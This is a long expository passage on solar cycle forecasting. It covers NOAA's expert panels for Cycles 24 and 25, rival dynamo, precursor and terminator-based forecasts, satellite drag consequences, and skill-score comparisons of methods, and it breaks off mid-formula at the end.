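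Eleven of the twelve members voted, so the description of the panel as "evenly split" in NOAA's *Next Solar Storm Cycle Will Start Late* (2007) must be approximate. The average cycle fell in the gap between the two forecast ranges, from 100 to 120, so both camps ruled it out, even though it was roughly the midpoint of their forecasts. Biesecker said in his briefing that the disagreement came down to the length of the Sun's memory, which the strong-cycle camp assumed was 20 to 30 years and the weak-cycle camp assumed was 11.

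NOAA published the forecast before the panel had resolved its disagreement because customers had been asking for a forecast for more than a year. Some readers thought the panel had agreed. Scientific American's *Solar Forecast* called the forecast a "compromise" and said that the experts had reached a consensus.

Thirteen years later Nandy (2020), in *Progress in Solar Cycle Predictions*, wrote that the panel "made an early declaration of a strong cycle" and had to reverse itself after the cycle had begun. He suggested that Dikpati's forecast may have influenced the panel. The published statements do not support his main claim. The March 2007 statement and the April announcement each give both numbers, and the June 2008 update, NOAA's *Solar Cycle 24 Prediction Issued April 2007* (2008), repeats them unchanged. His claim has some basis, though, because NOAA's April release mentions the panel's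 "earlier leaning toward a strong Cycle 24", which the late decline of Cycle 23 had helped to weaken. Nandy is also right that the final forecast came after the cycle had started. He was close to the dispute, as a co-author of the Yeates study and a contributor to the code that Choudhuri's group ran.

### What would change their minds

The panel published in advance what evidence would change each camp's mind, which expert committees seldom do. The conditions below come from the April 2007 briefing and release and from slides that Biesecker showed in May 2008.

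| Camp | Would reconsider if | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | The minimum came later than March 2008 | It came in December 2008 |
| Strong | No new-cycle spots appeared by mid-2008 | The first appeared on 4 January 2008 |
| Strong | The meridional flow, already weak, halved again | Hathaway later measured a faster flow |
| Strong | Someone showed clearly how polar fields could make low-latitude spots within a few years | Jiang and colleagues proposed a mechanism in July 2007 |
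| Weak | The polar field strengthened | It stayed weak |
| Weak | Geomagnetic activity rose before March 2008 | The solar wind slackened and magnetic storms became fewer |

Some of the conditions were better tests than others. The date of the first new spot was easy to check, but it was only loosely linked to the cycle's height, and it gave the strong-cycle camp no reason to change its position. Whether there had been a "clear demonstration" depended on who was judging. The late minimum was the most useful test, because large cycles usually start early. Hathaway had said so in 2006, when he expected the new cycle to begin around the end of that year. Dikpati's model, unusually, had forecast a cycle that was both strong and late.

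In May 2008 the test seemed to be going the other way. The smoothed sunspot number had dipped to 5.9 for September 2007 and edged up to 6.0 for October, and Biesecker asked in his slides whether the minimum had already passed. The panel reaffirmed March 2008 as its date for the minimum and stayed split. Then the spots almost disappeared. The smoothed number fell to 1.7 for both November and December 2008, the lowest at any minimum since 1913. In *Solar Cycle 24*, Biesecker and de Toma chose December as the minimum based on other evidence, such as its 28 spotless days against 16 in November. Cycle 23 had lasted about twelve and a half years, longer than all but two of the numbered cycles before it.

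### The forecast of May 2009

On 8 May 2009 the panel settled on a peak of 90 in May 2013. NOAA's *Solar Cycle Progression* (2009) called this "a consensus opinion, not a unanimous decision" and said a supermajority had supported it. *New Solar Cycle Prediction* (Phillips, 2009), a NASA news story, described the decision as almost unanimous. The panel also placed the minimum in December 2008, which was still a forecast because the smoothed series was valid only through September 2008.

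According to *Scientists Predict Solar Cycle 24 to Peak in 2013*, an article from ARRL, the American amateur radio association, the panel members agreed on a moderately weak cycle because the Sun had stayed quiet. The precursor methods also no longer gave conflicting forecasts. In *Update, or Lack Thereof, to the Solar Cycle 24 Prediction*, Biesecker supported the forecast with the polar field and the geomagnetic record, including a version by Thompson, whose 2006 forecast had been 180. The panel could agree on a small cycle without agreeing on how long the Sun's memory lasts, and the announcement did not mention memory.

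Pesnell, NASA's lead representative, did not claim victory for his side. "It turns out that none of the models were really correct," he told Phillips, adding that the minimum had lasted far beyond what the panel predicted in 2007. He was right about the timing, but it was too early to judge the height of the cycle because the peak was still years away. Pesnell told readers to mark May 2013 on their calendars for the peak, "but use a pencil". In 2007 Biesecker had rated the panel's confidence as "high" for the date of the minimum and only "moderate" for the peaks. The minimum came nine months later than predicted, outside the stated range, while the lower of the two predicted peaks proved nearly right.

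### The outcome

Cycle 24 first peaked at 98.3 in March 2012 and then reached a higher peak of 116.4 in April 2014, both on the Version 2 scale, according to Solar Cycle Science, a website on cycle research. On Version 1, the scale the panel used, the maximum was 81.9.

| Forecast | Peak | Error in height | Expected date | Error in date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007, strong cycle | 140 ± 20 | +71% | October 2011 | 30 months early |
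| 2007, weak cycle | 90 ± 10 | +10% | August 2012 | 20 months early |
| 2009, final | 90 | +10% | May 2013 | 11 months early |

Every predicted date for the maximum was too early. Part of the error in 2007 came from a late minimum, which delayed the rest of the cycle, but the final forecast had the minimum right and still missed the maximum by almost a year. The cycle took 64 months to climb, compared with the usual three or four years. It also had two peaks, which made the official date of the maximum somewhat arbitrary. The weak-cycle camp's predicted date, August 2012, was only five months after the first peak.

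The panel had planned to update its forecast every year, but it made no revisions once the cycle was under way. Biesecker explained that the forecast was "right…enough". A little over two years into the cycle, others were forecasting peaks of 90, 82, 76 and 59, and he saw no point in revising the number while everybody agreed that the cycle would be small. The forecast of 82, which also put the peak in early 2014, came from an index that combines the polar field with the Sun's radio emission, and it was almost exactly right. Hathaway forecast 59 from the geomagnetic record, which had given him 160 in 2006. To revise its forecast, the panel would have had to know which of these to follow. Biesecker suggested that the next panel might forecast only whether a cycle would be small (90 or below), average, or large (140 or above).

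### How much credit the models earned

Choudhuri's group forecast the height of Cycle 24 almost exactly, while Dikpati's forecast was about twice the actual peak. But Hathaway had argued, in *Does the current minimum validate (or invalidate) cycle prediction methods?* (2010), that neither dynamo model was ready to be used for prediction. New measurements showed that the meridional flow at the surface was faster before the 2008 minimum than before the 1996 minimum. In both models, a faster flow should have made Cycle 23 shorter and its polar field stronger. Cycle 23 was instead one of the longest on record and left a weak polar field.

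His argument does not undermine the polar field method. The weak-cycle model used the observed polar field as input, and its prediction of about 80 was nearly the same as what Svalgaard's simple proportion gives. The simulation added a reason to expect the proportion to hold, and its makers had to correct that reason within months. The Cycle 24 result therefore supports the polar field as a precursor more than it supports any particular dynamo model.

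Some researchers close to the successful forecast said much the same. Before the outcome was known, Nandy wrote in *Outstanding Issues in Solar Dynamo Theory* (2009) that a forecast that matched reality would be "more fortuitous than a vindication of the model". Choudhuri, in *Predicting a solar cycle before its onset using a flux transport dynamo model* (2018), attributed his group's success to "a combination of intuition and luck". One success could not show whether the group had only been lucky, so *A dynamo-based prediction of solar cycle 25* (2021) applied their model to the next cycle.

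## The Cycle 25 panel, 2018 to 2026

The weak Cycle 24 gave solar physicists a favourite method. The forecasts closest to its peak had relied on the Sun's polar field, and the next panel did not repeat the dispute of 2007. It agreed on a preliminary forecast two months after submissions closed, expected a near copy of Cycle 24, and missed the peak by 29%. (All sunspot numbers in this section are Version 2 unless marked otherwise.)

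### From 61 forecasts to one

In their December 2018 call, Biesecker and Upton promised to represent "differing techniques and viewpoints" adequately. They asked for predictions of Cycle 25's start date, the height of its peak, and any difference between the Sun's northern and southern hemispheres.

Lisa Upton, a solar physicist at Space Systems Research Corporation, chaired the panel with Biesecker. The other ten members came from institutes in the United States, Germany, Belgium, Britain, Sweden, Japan and China, and from a US Air Force weather squadron. They included Robert Cameron, a critic of Dikpati's model. The panel did not include Dikpati, Hathaway, Thompson, Svalgaard or Pesnell, who had all taken positions on Cycle 24 in 2006.

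The chairs' slides for the Solar Cycle 25 Prediction Panel count about 61 forecasts. Climatology, spectral or statistical methods, and precursors account for about 12 each, and simulations of the Sun account for about nine. NOAA puts the number at "nearly 50". The panel invited submissions and also searched the literature, so the larger figure probably includes forecasts it found there.

The forecasts ranged from about 30, below the weakest peak on record, to about 250, near the strongest. On the Version 1 scale that is roughly 18 to 150, compared with the slides' range of 40 to 210 for the Cycle 24 forecasts. Forecasters as a group had therefore lowered their forecasts after a weak cycle.

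On 5 April 2019 the panel announced a preliminary forecast of a peak between 95 and 130, some time from 2023 to 2026. Upton told the National Weather Service (2019) that Cycle 25 would be "another fairly weak cycle, preceded by a long, deep minimum". The press release was easy to misread, because it gave the new range on Version 2 but the peak of Cycle 24 as 82, which is the Version 1 figure. A reader comparing these numbers would have expected a stronger cycle than the last one, but the Version 2 peak of Cycle 24 was 116, which is within the forecast range.

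NOAA published the final forecast on 9 December 2019 in *Solar Cycle 25 Forecast Update* (2019). It predicted a solar minimum in April 2020 (±6 months) and a peak of 115 ± 10 in July 2025 (±8 months). NOAA described such a cycle as "average in intensity", although 115 is 64% of the average peak of 179.

Since April, the range for the height had narrowed from ±17.5 to ±10, and the range for the date from four calendar years to 16 months.

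### Why the panel expected a weak cycle

Two of the chairs' slides carry the heading "All indications point to a weak cycle!!!" The indications were a polar field like that of the previous minimum, a long minimum, and the appearance of the first new spots at low latitudes.

The polar field was the best of these. It had been weak before Cycle 24, and the field before Cycle 25 looked much the same. Svalgaard (2020), in *Prediction of Solar Cycle 25*, put figures on the comparison using the dipole moment, the difference between the fields at the two poles. It averaged 112 microteslas in the three years before Cycle 24 began and 129 in the three years before Cycle 25. A straight line through the four earlier cycles gives

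next peak = 32.7 + 0.74 × (dipole moment)

and so about 128 for Cycle 25. Taken literally, then, the panel's strongest evidence pointed slightly above its own forecast, though still far below the eventual peak. For the line to give 161, the dipole moment would have had to be about 173, a third more than the measured value.

The chairs knew this evidence had a weakness. In a list of what their field still needed, they wrote that "we don't really have good measurements" of the polar regions. They also wrote that forecasters can predict a cycle only right before it happens.

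The long minimum mattered because extended minima tend to come before weak cycles. The panel predicted that the minimum would come in April 2020, which would have made Cycle 24 the seventh longest on record, at 11.4 years. It came in December 2019, within the panel's stated range but four months before the central date, so Cycle 24 lasted 11.0 years, which is average. The length of Cycle 24 therefore no longer pointed to a weak Cycle 25, although the minimum was still long, with the smoothed sunspot number below 10 from March 2018 to August 2020.

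The latitude of the first spots was an even less reliable guide. Strong cycles tend to begin with spots far from the equator, and the panel thought the new spots were too close to it for a strong cycle. Six months later other researchers, discussed below, cited spots at about 40° as an early sign of a strong cycle. The average latitude of the spots peaked at 23.2° in August 2020, according to *SC25 Tracking* (2021), a page that the Solar-Terrestrial Centre of Excellence (STCE) in Brussels still updates. The peak was a little earlier and higher than usual, but the centre did not consider it remarkable.

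The panel's forecast was also almost identical to the persistence forecast of 116, made by assuming that the next cycle will repeat the last. The 1996 panel had likewise forecast a near repeat of the previous cycle. Both panels had physical or statistical reasons for their numbers, but their forecasts added almost nothing to that assumption.

The panel stated with "high confidence" that Cycle 25 would end the run of ever weaker cycles since Cycle 21, and it was right. Upton was also right that there was no sign of another Maunder Minimum.

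### A forecast of 233

The most prominent dissent came from the National Center for Atmospheric Research, where Dikpati's group had forecast a strong Cycle 24. *Overlapping Magnetic Activity Cycles and the Sunspot Number* (McIntosh, Chapman and colleagues, June 2020) forecast a peak of 233, which would put Cycle 25 among the strongest ever observed. The paper's discussion was headed "Our Outside-The-Consensus Forecast".

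Their argument starts from the Sun's 22-year magnetic cycle:

1. In each hemisphere a band of magnetic field forms at a latitude of about 55° and moves to the equator over about 19 years. A new band sets out roughly every 11 years, so old and new bands overlap.
2. Neighbouring bands have opposite polarity and partly cancel each other. Spots can form only from what is left over, so a long overlap should produce a weak cycle.
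3. The overlap ends when the old bands of the two hemispheres meet at the equator and cancel. McIntosh calls this event a terminator. Spots then multiply at middle latitudes within about one rotation of the Sun.

Nobody can observe the bands directly over centuries, so the researchers used the time between terminators as a measure of overlap. They dated past terminators with a Hilbert transform, a mathematical operation that converts an uneven oscillation into a steadily advancing phase, like the position of a clock hand. Applied to the monthly sunspot record since 1749, it gave them 24 intervals to compare with peaks. The length of an interval had no clear relation to the cycle inside it, but it did go with the height of the following one:

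next peak = 516 − 30.5 × (years between terminators)

The correlation was −0.8. The previous terminator had come in early 2011, and the team expected the next in about May 2020. That 9.3-year interval gave a predicted peak of 233, with a 68% chance of a peak between 204 and 254 and a 95% chance of one between 153 and 305. The team said the official forecast would hold if the terminator came more than two years late.

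The terminator came about 19 months late. The team placed it in mid-December 2021, after what it called two false starts. In February 2022 McIntosh said the forecast was final, at 190 ± 20 (Space Weather Archive, *The Termination Event has Arrived*, 2022). The last version, in McIntosh, Leamon and Egeland's *Deciphering Solar Magnetic Activity* (2022), was 184, with a 68% range of ±17, a 95% range of ±63, and a maximum between late 2023 and mid-2024. The team had not changed the formula, which lowers the forecast by 30.5 points for each year of delay, so the late terminator alone accounts for the drop from 233 to 184.

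The revision shows a limit of the method. A terminator comes a year or more after solar minimum, and in this case it came two years after. Forecasting a cycle before it starts therefore means forecasting the terminator first, and a one-year error in its date changes the cycle forecast by 30 points. McIntosh and colleagues noted in 2020 that their formula would have got Cycle 24 right, but only once the terminator of 2011 had arrived, more than two years into that cycle.

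### The peak of October 2024

Sunspots increased quickly in 2022, and the smoothed number passed the panel's upper limit of 125 in June 2023, at 125.3. It fell back below the limit for four months, then rose clearly above it, reaching 127.9 in November 2023 and 136.9 in February 2024, according to the Bureau of Meteorology's *Monthly Sunspot Numbers* (2026). It peaked at 160.9 in October 2024. In July 2025, the month the panel had predicted for the maximum, it was 122.5 and falling.

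The pause in 2023 coincided with a change in which hemisphere of the Sun was more active. The STCE reports that the northern hemisphere dominated from early 2022 until late 2023 and the southern hemisphere in the year of the peak. In April 2019, the panel had hoped to forecast such differences between the hemispheres for the first time.

The size of the miss is simple to work out:

- Height: 160.9 − 115 = 45.9, or 4.6 times the stated half-width of 10. The forecast was 29% too low.
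- Date: October 2024 is nine months before July 2025, and the stated range allowed eight.

The nine months are explained by a minimum that came four months earlier than the panel expected and a rise that took 58 months instead of 63.

NOAA never attached a probability to the ±10. Its website says only that the panel expected the maximum "could be between 105-125". If the panel had meant one standard deviation of a normal distribution, a miss this large should occur a few times in a million. Past peaks have a standard deviation of 57, so ±10 implied that the panel had removed more than four fifths of the usual uncertainty before the cycle had properly begun. *Solar Cycle 25 reached its maximum in October 2024*, from the Brussels data centre SIDC, calls the range "very narrow".

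The April forecast, with its wider ranges, did a little better. The upper end of its range for the height was still 31 points too low, but its window for the date included October 2024. The panel later narrowed that window and excluded the correct date.

| Forecast | Issued | Peak | Error of central value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel, preliminary | April 2019 | 95 to 130 | −30% |
| Panel, final | December 2019 | 115 ± 10 | −29% |
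| McIntosh and colleagues, first | June 2020 | 233 (204 to 254) | +45% |
| McIntosh and colleagues, second | February 2022 | 190 ± 20 | +18% |
| McIntosh and colleagues, last | January 2023 | 184 ± 17 | +14% |

McIntosh's team was right in 2020 that the panel's forecast was too low, and *Scientists finally acknowledge that they got their solar cycle predictions wrong*, a Live Science news story, presents the team's dissent as a warning that officials ignored. Most of the more than 100 forecasts that Foxon (2025) reviewed in *Solar Cycles* also fell short of the peak. But the team's first forecast, 233, was further from the peak than the panel's 115, although its wide 95% range did include the outcome, near the lower edge. The team's revised forecasts were closer than the panel's, but they drew on two or three years of data from the cycle itself.

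Cycle 25 also remained below average. It was stronger than Cycle 24 and weaker than Cycle 23, so the panel was right that the cycle would be below average but wrong about its size.

### What the forecast meant for satellites

Capella Space, an American company that takes radar images of the Earth from small satellites, designed its first commercial generation around the panel's forecast. *Doing Battle with the Sun*, by Shambaugh (2024), who works for the company, reports that in 2020 its engineers combined the forecast with the drag they expected on the satellites. They concluded that the thrusters could keep a satellite up for its intended three years from a starting height of 525 kilometres.

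In April 2022 the satellites began sinking noticeably faster. The panel's curve implied an air density of 1.7 × 10⁻¹³ kilograms per cubic metre that month for a typical orbit at 500 kilometres, but the actual density was about 4.2 × 10⁻¹³, two and a half times as much. Capella calculated that six of its seven satellites would burn up before the end of the year. It used propellant to raise their orbits, paid for a dedicated rocket to put the next two near 600 kilometres, and devised a low-drag way of flying that lengthened a satellite's life by 24%.

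The cycle forecast was only part of Capella's problem. Its satellites carry a mesh reflector 3.5 metres across and are two to ten times as sensitive to drag as typical craft. That sensitivity also turned out to be 44% higher than the company had planned for. A magnetic storm caused a better-known loss in February 2022, when 38 of 49 new Starlink satellites burned up. NOAA had forecast that storm accurately, and the cycle forecast was not to blame.

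Still, the panel's number was in wide use. NASA's software for estimating when a satellite will re-enter used it, and CelesTrak, a popular source of orbital data, did so until May 2023. A stated range matters in such tools because regulators who want dead satellites to come down quickly must allow for a quiet Sun, while operators who want live ones to stay up must allow for an active one.

Another forecast available at the time had almost the same central estimate but a far more useful range. Drag calculations use the Sun's radio emission at 10.7 centimetres, measured in solar flux units. The panel's predicted peak converts to 138 ± 8 in those units. In August 2020, NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center forecast a peak of 145, with a 90% range from 102 to 229. The observed smoothed peak was about 195. Shambaugh notes that planning on the upper part of Marshall's range would have worked. Capella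 instead used an unpublished update from McIntosh's group, which matched what its satellites were experiencing in 2022.

Cycle 25 was also more active than its sunspot number suggested. The STCE found that its radio emission peaked slightly above that of Cycle 23, although its sunspot number was about 11% lower. Assuming that Cycle 25 would resemble Cycle 24, the centre forecast 76 flares of the strongest class, X, for the whole cycle, but 107 had occurred by the end of September 2026.

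### Why NOAA replaced the forecast

Mark Miesch, a University of Colorado scientist who leads the work on the solar cycle at NOAA's forecasting centre, writes in *Solar Cycle Progression Updated Prediction (Experimental)* (2024) that the 2019 panel, unlike the two before it, "made no provision for updating the forecast". However, the STCE draws the panel's curve with its maximum moved forward to August 2024 and credits the change to the panel, though the height is still 115.

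NOAA first responded in February 2023 by redrawing its chart to show the panel's full range, including the uncertainty about when the cycle had started. On 25 October 2023 it issued a new forecast, which predicted a maximum of 137 to 173 between January and October 2024. Miesch explained in the National Weather Service's *New experimental forecast will provide more accurate predictions, updated monthly* (2023) that the old forecast was no longer reliable enough for customers, many of whom plan years ahead.

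At that date the panel's forecast of the peak's height had not yet failed. Because of the smoothing delay, the latest smoothed number was 121.1, for March 2023, which was inside the forecast range of 105 to 125. But the forecast path had already failed, because the Sun had reached the panel's peak level more than two years ahead of schedule. A cycle that rises so early normally goes on to a higher peak.

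The new forecast began as an experiment on a test website, while the panel's forecast stayed on NOAA's main page through the actual maximum and for several months afterwards. *Operational Implementation of Updated Solar Cycle 25 Prediction Product* (Entwistle, 2025) announced in late February 2025 that the new forecast would replace the panel's around 31 March.

### How the monthly forecast works

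NOAA's method needs no measurement of the polar field and no model of the Sun's interior. It fits a standard curve to the sunspots counted so far. Hathaway and two colleagues proposed the curve in 1994:

f(t) = A(t − t₀)³ / (exp[(t − t₀)²/b²] − c)

Here f is the sunspot number and t is the time in months. Early in a cycle the cubic term dominates and the curve climbs. Later the exponential overtakes it and the curve falls, more slowly than it rose. A mainly sets the height and t₀ the starting point, which usually lies about four months before the official minimum. The remaining two quantities control the width and the lopsidedness, and NOAA does not fit them separately:

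b = 15.6 + 8.18 × A^(−1/4)

c = 0.42

The formula for b builds in the Waldmeier effect by making b smaller as A grows, and the curve peaks about 1.15b months after t₀. For a peak of 115, b is about 60 and the maximum comes about 69 months after t₀. For a peak of 161, b is about 52 and the maximum comes about 60 months after t₀, or roughly 56 months after minimum. The real cycle peaked 58 months after minimum. A forecaster who uses this curve and predicts too low a peak will therefore also predict too late a date for it.

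The 2019 panel drew its forecast with the same curve and the same formulas for b and c, which Hathaway had recalibrated for Version 2. The difference is in A and t₀, which the panel chose by weighing the forecasts it had collected and which NOAA now refits every month to the observed counts.

This kind of fit can overreact. Three years into Cycle 24, activity had just risen sharply, and a curve fitted then would have overshot later sunspot numbers by as much as 100. NOAA therefore averages each month's fit with the fit made nine months earlier. Tests on past cycles gave only modest support for averaging. Three years into a cycle, it reduced the worst errors but increased the typical error. By 3.6 years it reduced the typical error as well, and Cycle 25 had passed that age when NOAA launched the product. Gaps of six or twelve months gave no clear advantage over nine.

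The ranges come from the method's own record:

1. NOAA takes Cycles 6 to 24, which makes 19. It leaves out the first five because their observations are too sparse.
2. For each one it makes the forecast that the method would have made at the same age as the current cycle.
3. It subtracts the forecast from what happened, month by month, and sorts the overestimates and underestimates separately.
4. It shades three bands around the new forecast, which should contain the smoothed number 25%, 50% and 75% of the time.

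The range NOAA quotes for the peak is the middle band, so it should contain the actual peak about half the time. In October 2023, with almost four years of the cycle observed, that band was 36 points wide, from 137 to 173. Before the cycle had clearly begun, the panel had given a range only 20 points wide.

Even these bands may be somewhat too narrow. Hathaway and colleagues chose the shape of the curve to match past cycles, and the test cycles are largely the same ones, so the test is not fully independent. The formula also cannot produce a peak with two humps, which is common.

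### Early results

The first two monthly forecasts had central values of 154 and 152. The small change pleased Miesch, who had worried that forecasts that jumped around would be of little use. But applied to earlier months, the method would have given 184 in May 2022, and its forecasts would have stabilised only around the end of that year, three years into the cycle.

The actual peak of 160.9 was 7 points above the first central value and inside the range. It came in October 2024, the last month of the forecast window and one month after the central estimate. According to the SIDC, NOAA forecast in 2024 that the peak would be between 137 and 164 and would come between February 2024 and January 2025. That forecast was also correct. The SIDC's own forecast, a peak of 138 to 161 between May and October 2024, was correct too, but the actual peak was only 0.1 below the upper limit and came in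 the last month of the window.

The task was harder than it looks in hindsight, because the monthly count had fallen from about 160 in June and July 2023 to 100 in October, and someone following it could reasonably have thought that the maximum had passed. Upton and Hathaway (2023), who had the same data, wrote that Cycle 25 "has revealed itself as a small cycle" and expected a lower peak than NOAA did, about 134. That was closer to the forecast of the panel Upton had co-chaired than to the eventual peak. They used the same family of curve as NOAA, but with different values for b and c, no averaging, and some weight on precursors. Miesch tested their version on past cycles and found that it generally did worse than NOAA's.

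One success for a band meant to be right half the time is little evidence that the bands have the correct width. It is better evidence that refitting a forecast beats leaving it alone. However, Miesch does not expect the fit to be reliable until about two years after minimum. NOAA expects Cycle 26 to begin between January 2029 and December 2032 and has issued no forecast for it. Designers of satellites that will fly through its maximum will need a forecast before the fit is reliable.

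## How physics-based and statistical methods scored, 2016 to 2026

NOAA's monthly fit works only once a cycle is under way, so anyone who needs a number earlier must still choose among the older methods. Solar physicists published more than 100 forecasts each for Cycles 24 and 25, enough to compare whole families of methods as well as the official panels. Forecasts from the Sun's polar field, which had done best on Cycle 24, were too low for Cycle 25, like almost every other early forecast. (All sunspot numbers in this section are Version 2 unless marked otherwise.)

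### The skill score

A forecast can look accurate merely because its subject hardly varies. Forecasters therefore compare a method with a reference forecast that takes no expertise, such as persistence or climatology. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, an Australian guide to checking weather forecasts, uses the word "skill" for the accuracy that a forecasting system adds beyond the reference. For solar cycles the usual reference is climatology:

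skill score = 1 − (mean squared error of the method) / (mean squared error of the climatological forecast)

A perfect method scores one, and a method no better than the average scores zero. Scores have no lower limit, as NOAA's *10.7 Solar Flux Forecast Skill Plot* notes for a similar score. Because the score uses squared errors, a method whose typical error is half that of the average scores 0.75.

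*Where is Solar Cycle 24?* (Biesecker, 2013) shows Hathaway's record of how nine methods did on Cycles 19 to 23. The table converts the typical (root-mean-square) errors of seven of them, measured in Version 1 sunspot numbers, into skill scores.

| Method | Typical error, Cycles 19 to 23 | Skill score | Error on Cycle 23 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of past cycles | 53.7 | 0 | −10.1 |
| Trend in past peaks | 46.3 | 0.26 | +17.8 |
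| Length of the previous cycle | 44.7 | 0.31 | +9.7 |
| Sunspot number at minimum | 40.6 | 0.43 | +1.8 |
| Ohl's rule | 29.7 | 0.69 | +22.2 |
| Feynman's rule | 29.5 | 0.70 | +41.1 |
| Thompson's rule | 24.1 | 0.80 | +40.1 |

The three geomagnetic rules have the best scores over five cycles but the largest errors on the last of them. On Cycle 23 alone, Thompson's rule would score about −15, because the plain average missed by only 10 points. On Cycle 19, which the average missed by 95, the rule would score 0.96. A skill score from a single cycle depends heavily on how close that cycle was to the average, and most published comparisons of methods cover only one cycle.

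### The tally for Cycle 24

In January 2016 Pesnell put the average of 105 forecasts of Cycle 24 at 106 ± 31 on the Version 1 scale, against an annual peak of about 80. The climatological forecast was 115. The mean squared error of a group of forecasts is the square of the average's miss plus the square of the spread. That gives 26² + 31², or about 1,640, compared with 35², or about 1,220, for climatology. The skill of the 105 forecasts was therefore about −0.3, meaning that picking one at random would have done worse, on this measure, than assuming an average cycle. Averaging all 105 first would have raised the skill to 0.45, because some of the errors cancel. But nobody could have calculated that average before the maximum, since the 105 include forecasts published during and after it.

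Pesnell also scored the forecasts by category, and only the polar field group had a significantly positive score. The climatological and statistical group contained both the highest and the lowest forecasts. The 24 spectral forecasts pointed to a slightly below-average cycle, but they varied so much that their one-standard-deviation range included both the long-term average and the actual peak. The six neural networks also disagreed widely, and Pesnell concluded that they "did no better than hand-crafted correlations". Aleida Higginson (2016) summarized his findings in Eos, a magazine for Earth and space scientists, writing that models that used only the sunspot number rarely beat the average of past maxima.

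However, Karak names only four polar field forecasts of Cycle 24, and one of them appeared in 2010, after the cycle had begun. A group this small can score well on one cycle by luck.

Nandy gives a higher average forecast for Cycle 24, 165 ± 43. The observed peak was 113.3 in the yearly averages, or 116.4 in the smoothed monthly series. His figure comes from Pesnell's earlier lists, from 2008 and 2012, with every forecast multiplied by about 1.43 to convert it to Version 2. On the Version 1 scale, his average is about 116, almost exactly the average of all past cycles. The earlier forecasters had therefore, on average, predicted an ordinary cycle, but Cycle 24 was the weakest in a century.

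Karak's review almost certainly mixes the two sunspot scales as well. It compares an average Cycle 24 forecast of 105.88, with a spread of 30, to a Version 2 peak of 113.3, which makes the forecasts look almost right. But that average nearly matches Pesnell's Version 1 result of 106 ± 31. Converted to Version 2, it is about 151, a third higher than the peak, which agrees with Karak's conclusion that forecasters had expected too strong a cycle.

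### The tally for Cycle 25

For Cycle 25, Karak collected more than 130 forecasts published up to 2024. They averaged 132, and the cycle peaked at 161. The table gives his figures for all the forecasts and for two groups, with skill scores calculated from them against the climatological forecast of 179.4.

| Group | Share of forecasts | Average and spread | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All methods | 100% | 132 ± 39 | −5.9 |
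| Machine learning | 26% | 133 ± 36 | −5.1 |
| Polar field | 19% | 122 ± 28 | −5.7 |

These scores are so low mainly because the average of past cycles missed by only 18 points, while peaks usually differ from that average by about 57. If the average had missed by 57, the same errors would have given all three groups a score of about 0.3. The low scores are good evidence that the average predicted this cycle better than the three groups did, but much weaker evidence about which methods to use next.

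Machine learning, which had become popular since Cycle 24, gave almost the same average and spread as the whole collection. Karak found that it did better only after the cycle had run for a few years, when a forecaster with a simple curve could also do better. The polar field group had the lowest average of the three. Its forecasts agreed with each other more closely than the rest, but their average was about 39 points too low.

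Timing made more difference than method. Karak writes that forecasts hardly improved before the cycle began and became more accurate only after 2022. In his list, the 18 forecasts he dates to 2021, when the cycle was one to two years old, average 113. The 18 from 2022 average 149 and the 19 from 2023 average 151. The average then falls to 139 for the 16 forecasts dated 2024, the year of the maximum, and one of those was 117 ± 3.

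### Four physical models that agreed

In 2020 Nandy looked at the physics-based forecasts of Cycle 25 separately and found that they had converged. All four that he counted used surface flux transport models.

| Forecast | Peak | Published range | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bhowmik and Nandy (2018) | 118 | 109 to 155 | −27% |
| Jiang and colleagues (2018) | 125 | 93 to 157 | −22% |
| Upton and Hathaway (2018) | 110 | none listed | −32% |
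| Labonville and colleagues (2019) | 89 | 75 to 118 | −45% |

Jiang's group, like Upton and Hathaway, simulated the polar field at the coming minimum, then predicted the sunspot number from the past relation between that field and the next peak. Bhowmik and Nandy fed their simulated field into a dynamo model. Labonville's group coupled a surface model and an interior model so that each affected the other throughout the run.

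The four central values average 110.5, with a standard deviation of 13.5. The two dynamo forecasts of Cycle 24 had averaged 179, with a standard deviation of 63. Nandy, who had co-written one of the four forecasts, argued that the spread was smaller because modellers' ideas about the dynamo had converged. Modellers now agreed that decaying spots produce the polar field and that the Sun's memory lasts one cycle.

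The peak was 50 points above the average of the four forecasts, and none of the three listed ranges included it. Even before the result, the agreement was weaker evidence than it looked because the models were not independent. All four started from much the same observations of spots on the surface and assumed that the polar field sets the next peak. If that relation was off for Cycle 25, all four would be wrong in the same direction. The improvement since Cycle 24 was also hard to measure because a spread calculated from two forecasts is unreliable.

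Forecasts of the polar field did improve, though. Upton and Hathaway ran 32 simulations from January 2016 to forecast the polar field at the start of 2020, and they updated the work in 2018. Later observations agreed with those forecasts, according to Solar Cycle Science's *Discover the Predictions!*, a page that Hathaway and Upton maintain. The error came in the next step, converting the polar field into a number of sunspots. When Hathaway and Upton applied the average past ratio between the two to the field measured at the December 2019 minimum, they got a peak of 120, which is still 25% too low.

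Nandy's more cautious statement was more accurate than his numbers. He called it "safe to say" that the cycle would be weak to moderately weak and would peak around 2024, give or take a year. The date was right, and the peak of 161 counts as moderately weak because he had defined moderate cycles as those between about 140 and 229. He also advised future panels to assess only methods with firm physical foundations, but a panel that had averaged the four physical models would have forecast about 110, slightly further off than the official 115.

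The method that had served Choudhuri's group so well on Cycle 24 gave 126 for Cycle 25, which was 22% too low.

### The forecast that matched the month

One statistical forecast accurately predicted both the height and the date of the peak, which the physical models failed to do. In 2018 Li and colleagues used relations among features of past cycles, such as their lengths and heights, to predict a peak of 168.5 ± 16.3 in October 2024. The cycle peaked that month at 160.9.

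That success came partly from two errors that cancelled out. Li and colleagues expected the cycle to begin in October 2020 and peak four years later. It began ten months early, in December 2019, and took ten months longer than expected to peak.

The forecast was also one of many. Nandy lists ten statistical forecasts of Cycle 25 with central values from 50 to 229. (The lowest dates from 2007, so it is presumably on Version 1 and corresponds to about 70 on Version 2.) The forecasts Karak lists, across all methods, average 132 with a standard deviation of 39. If they were normally distributed, about one in eight would fall within eight points of 161, or about 16 out of 130. His list contains at least ten that close, counting Li's. If every forecaster had also named a month, and the months were spread evenly over four years, the chance that at least one forecast would match both height and month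 by luck would be about one in four.

Some researchers also produced several forecasts at once. Dani and Sulistiani ran four machine-learning methods on sunspot data in 2019 and got peaks of 159, 110, 96 and 94. The first was almost perfect, but nobody could have known beforehand which of the four to believe. Pesnell had a similar experience. In 2020 his preferred index, which combines the polar field with the Sun's radio emission, gave 125 ± 40. He also tried a rule based on the number of spotless days around minimum:

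next peak = 242 − 0.33 × (most spotless days in a year)

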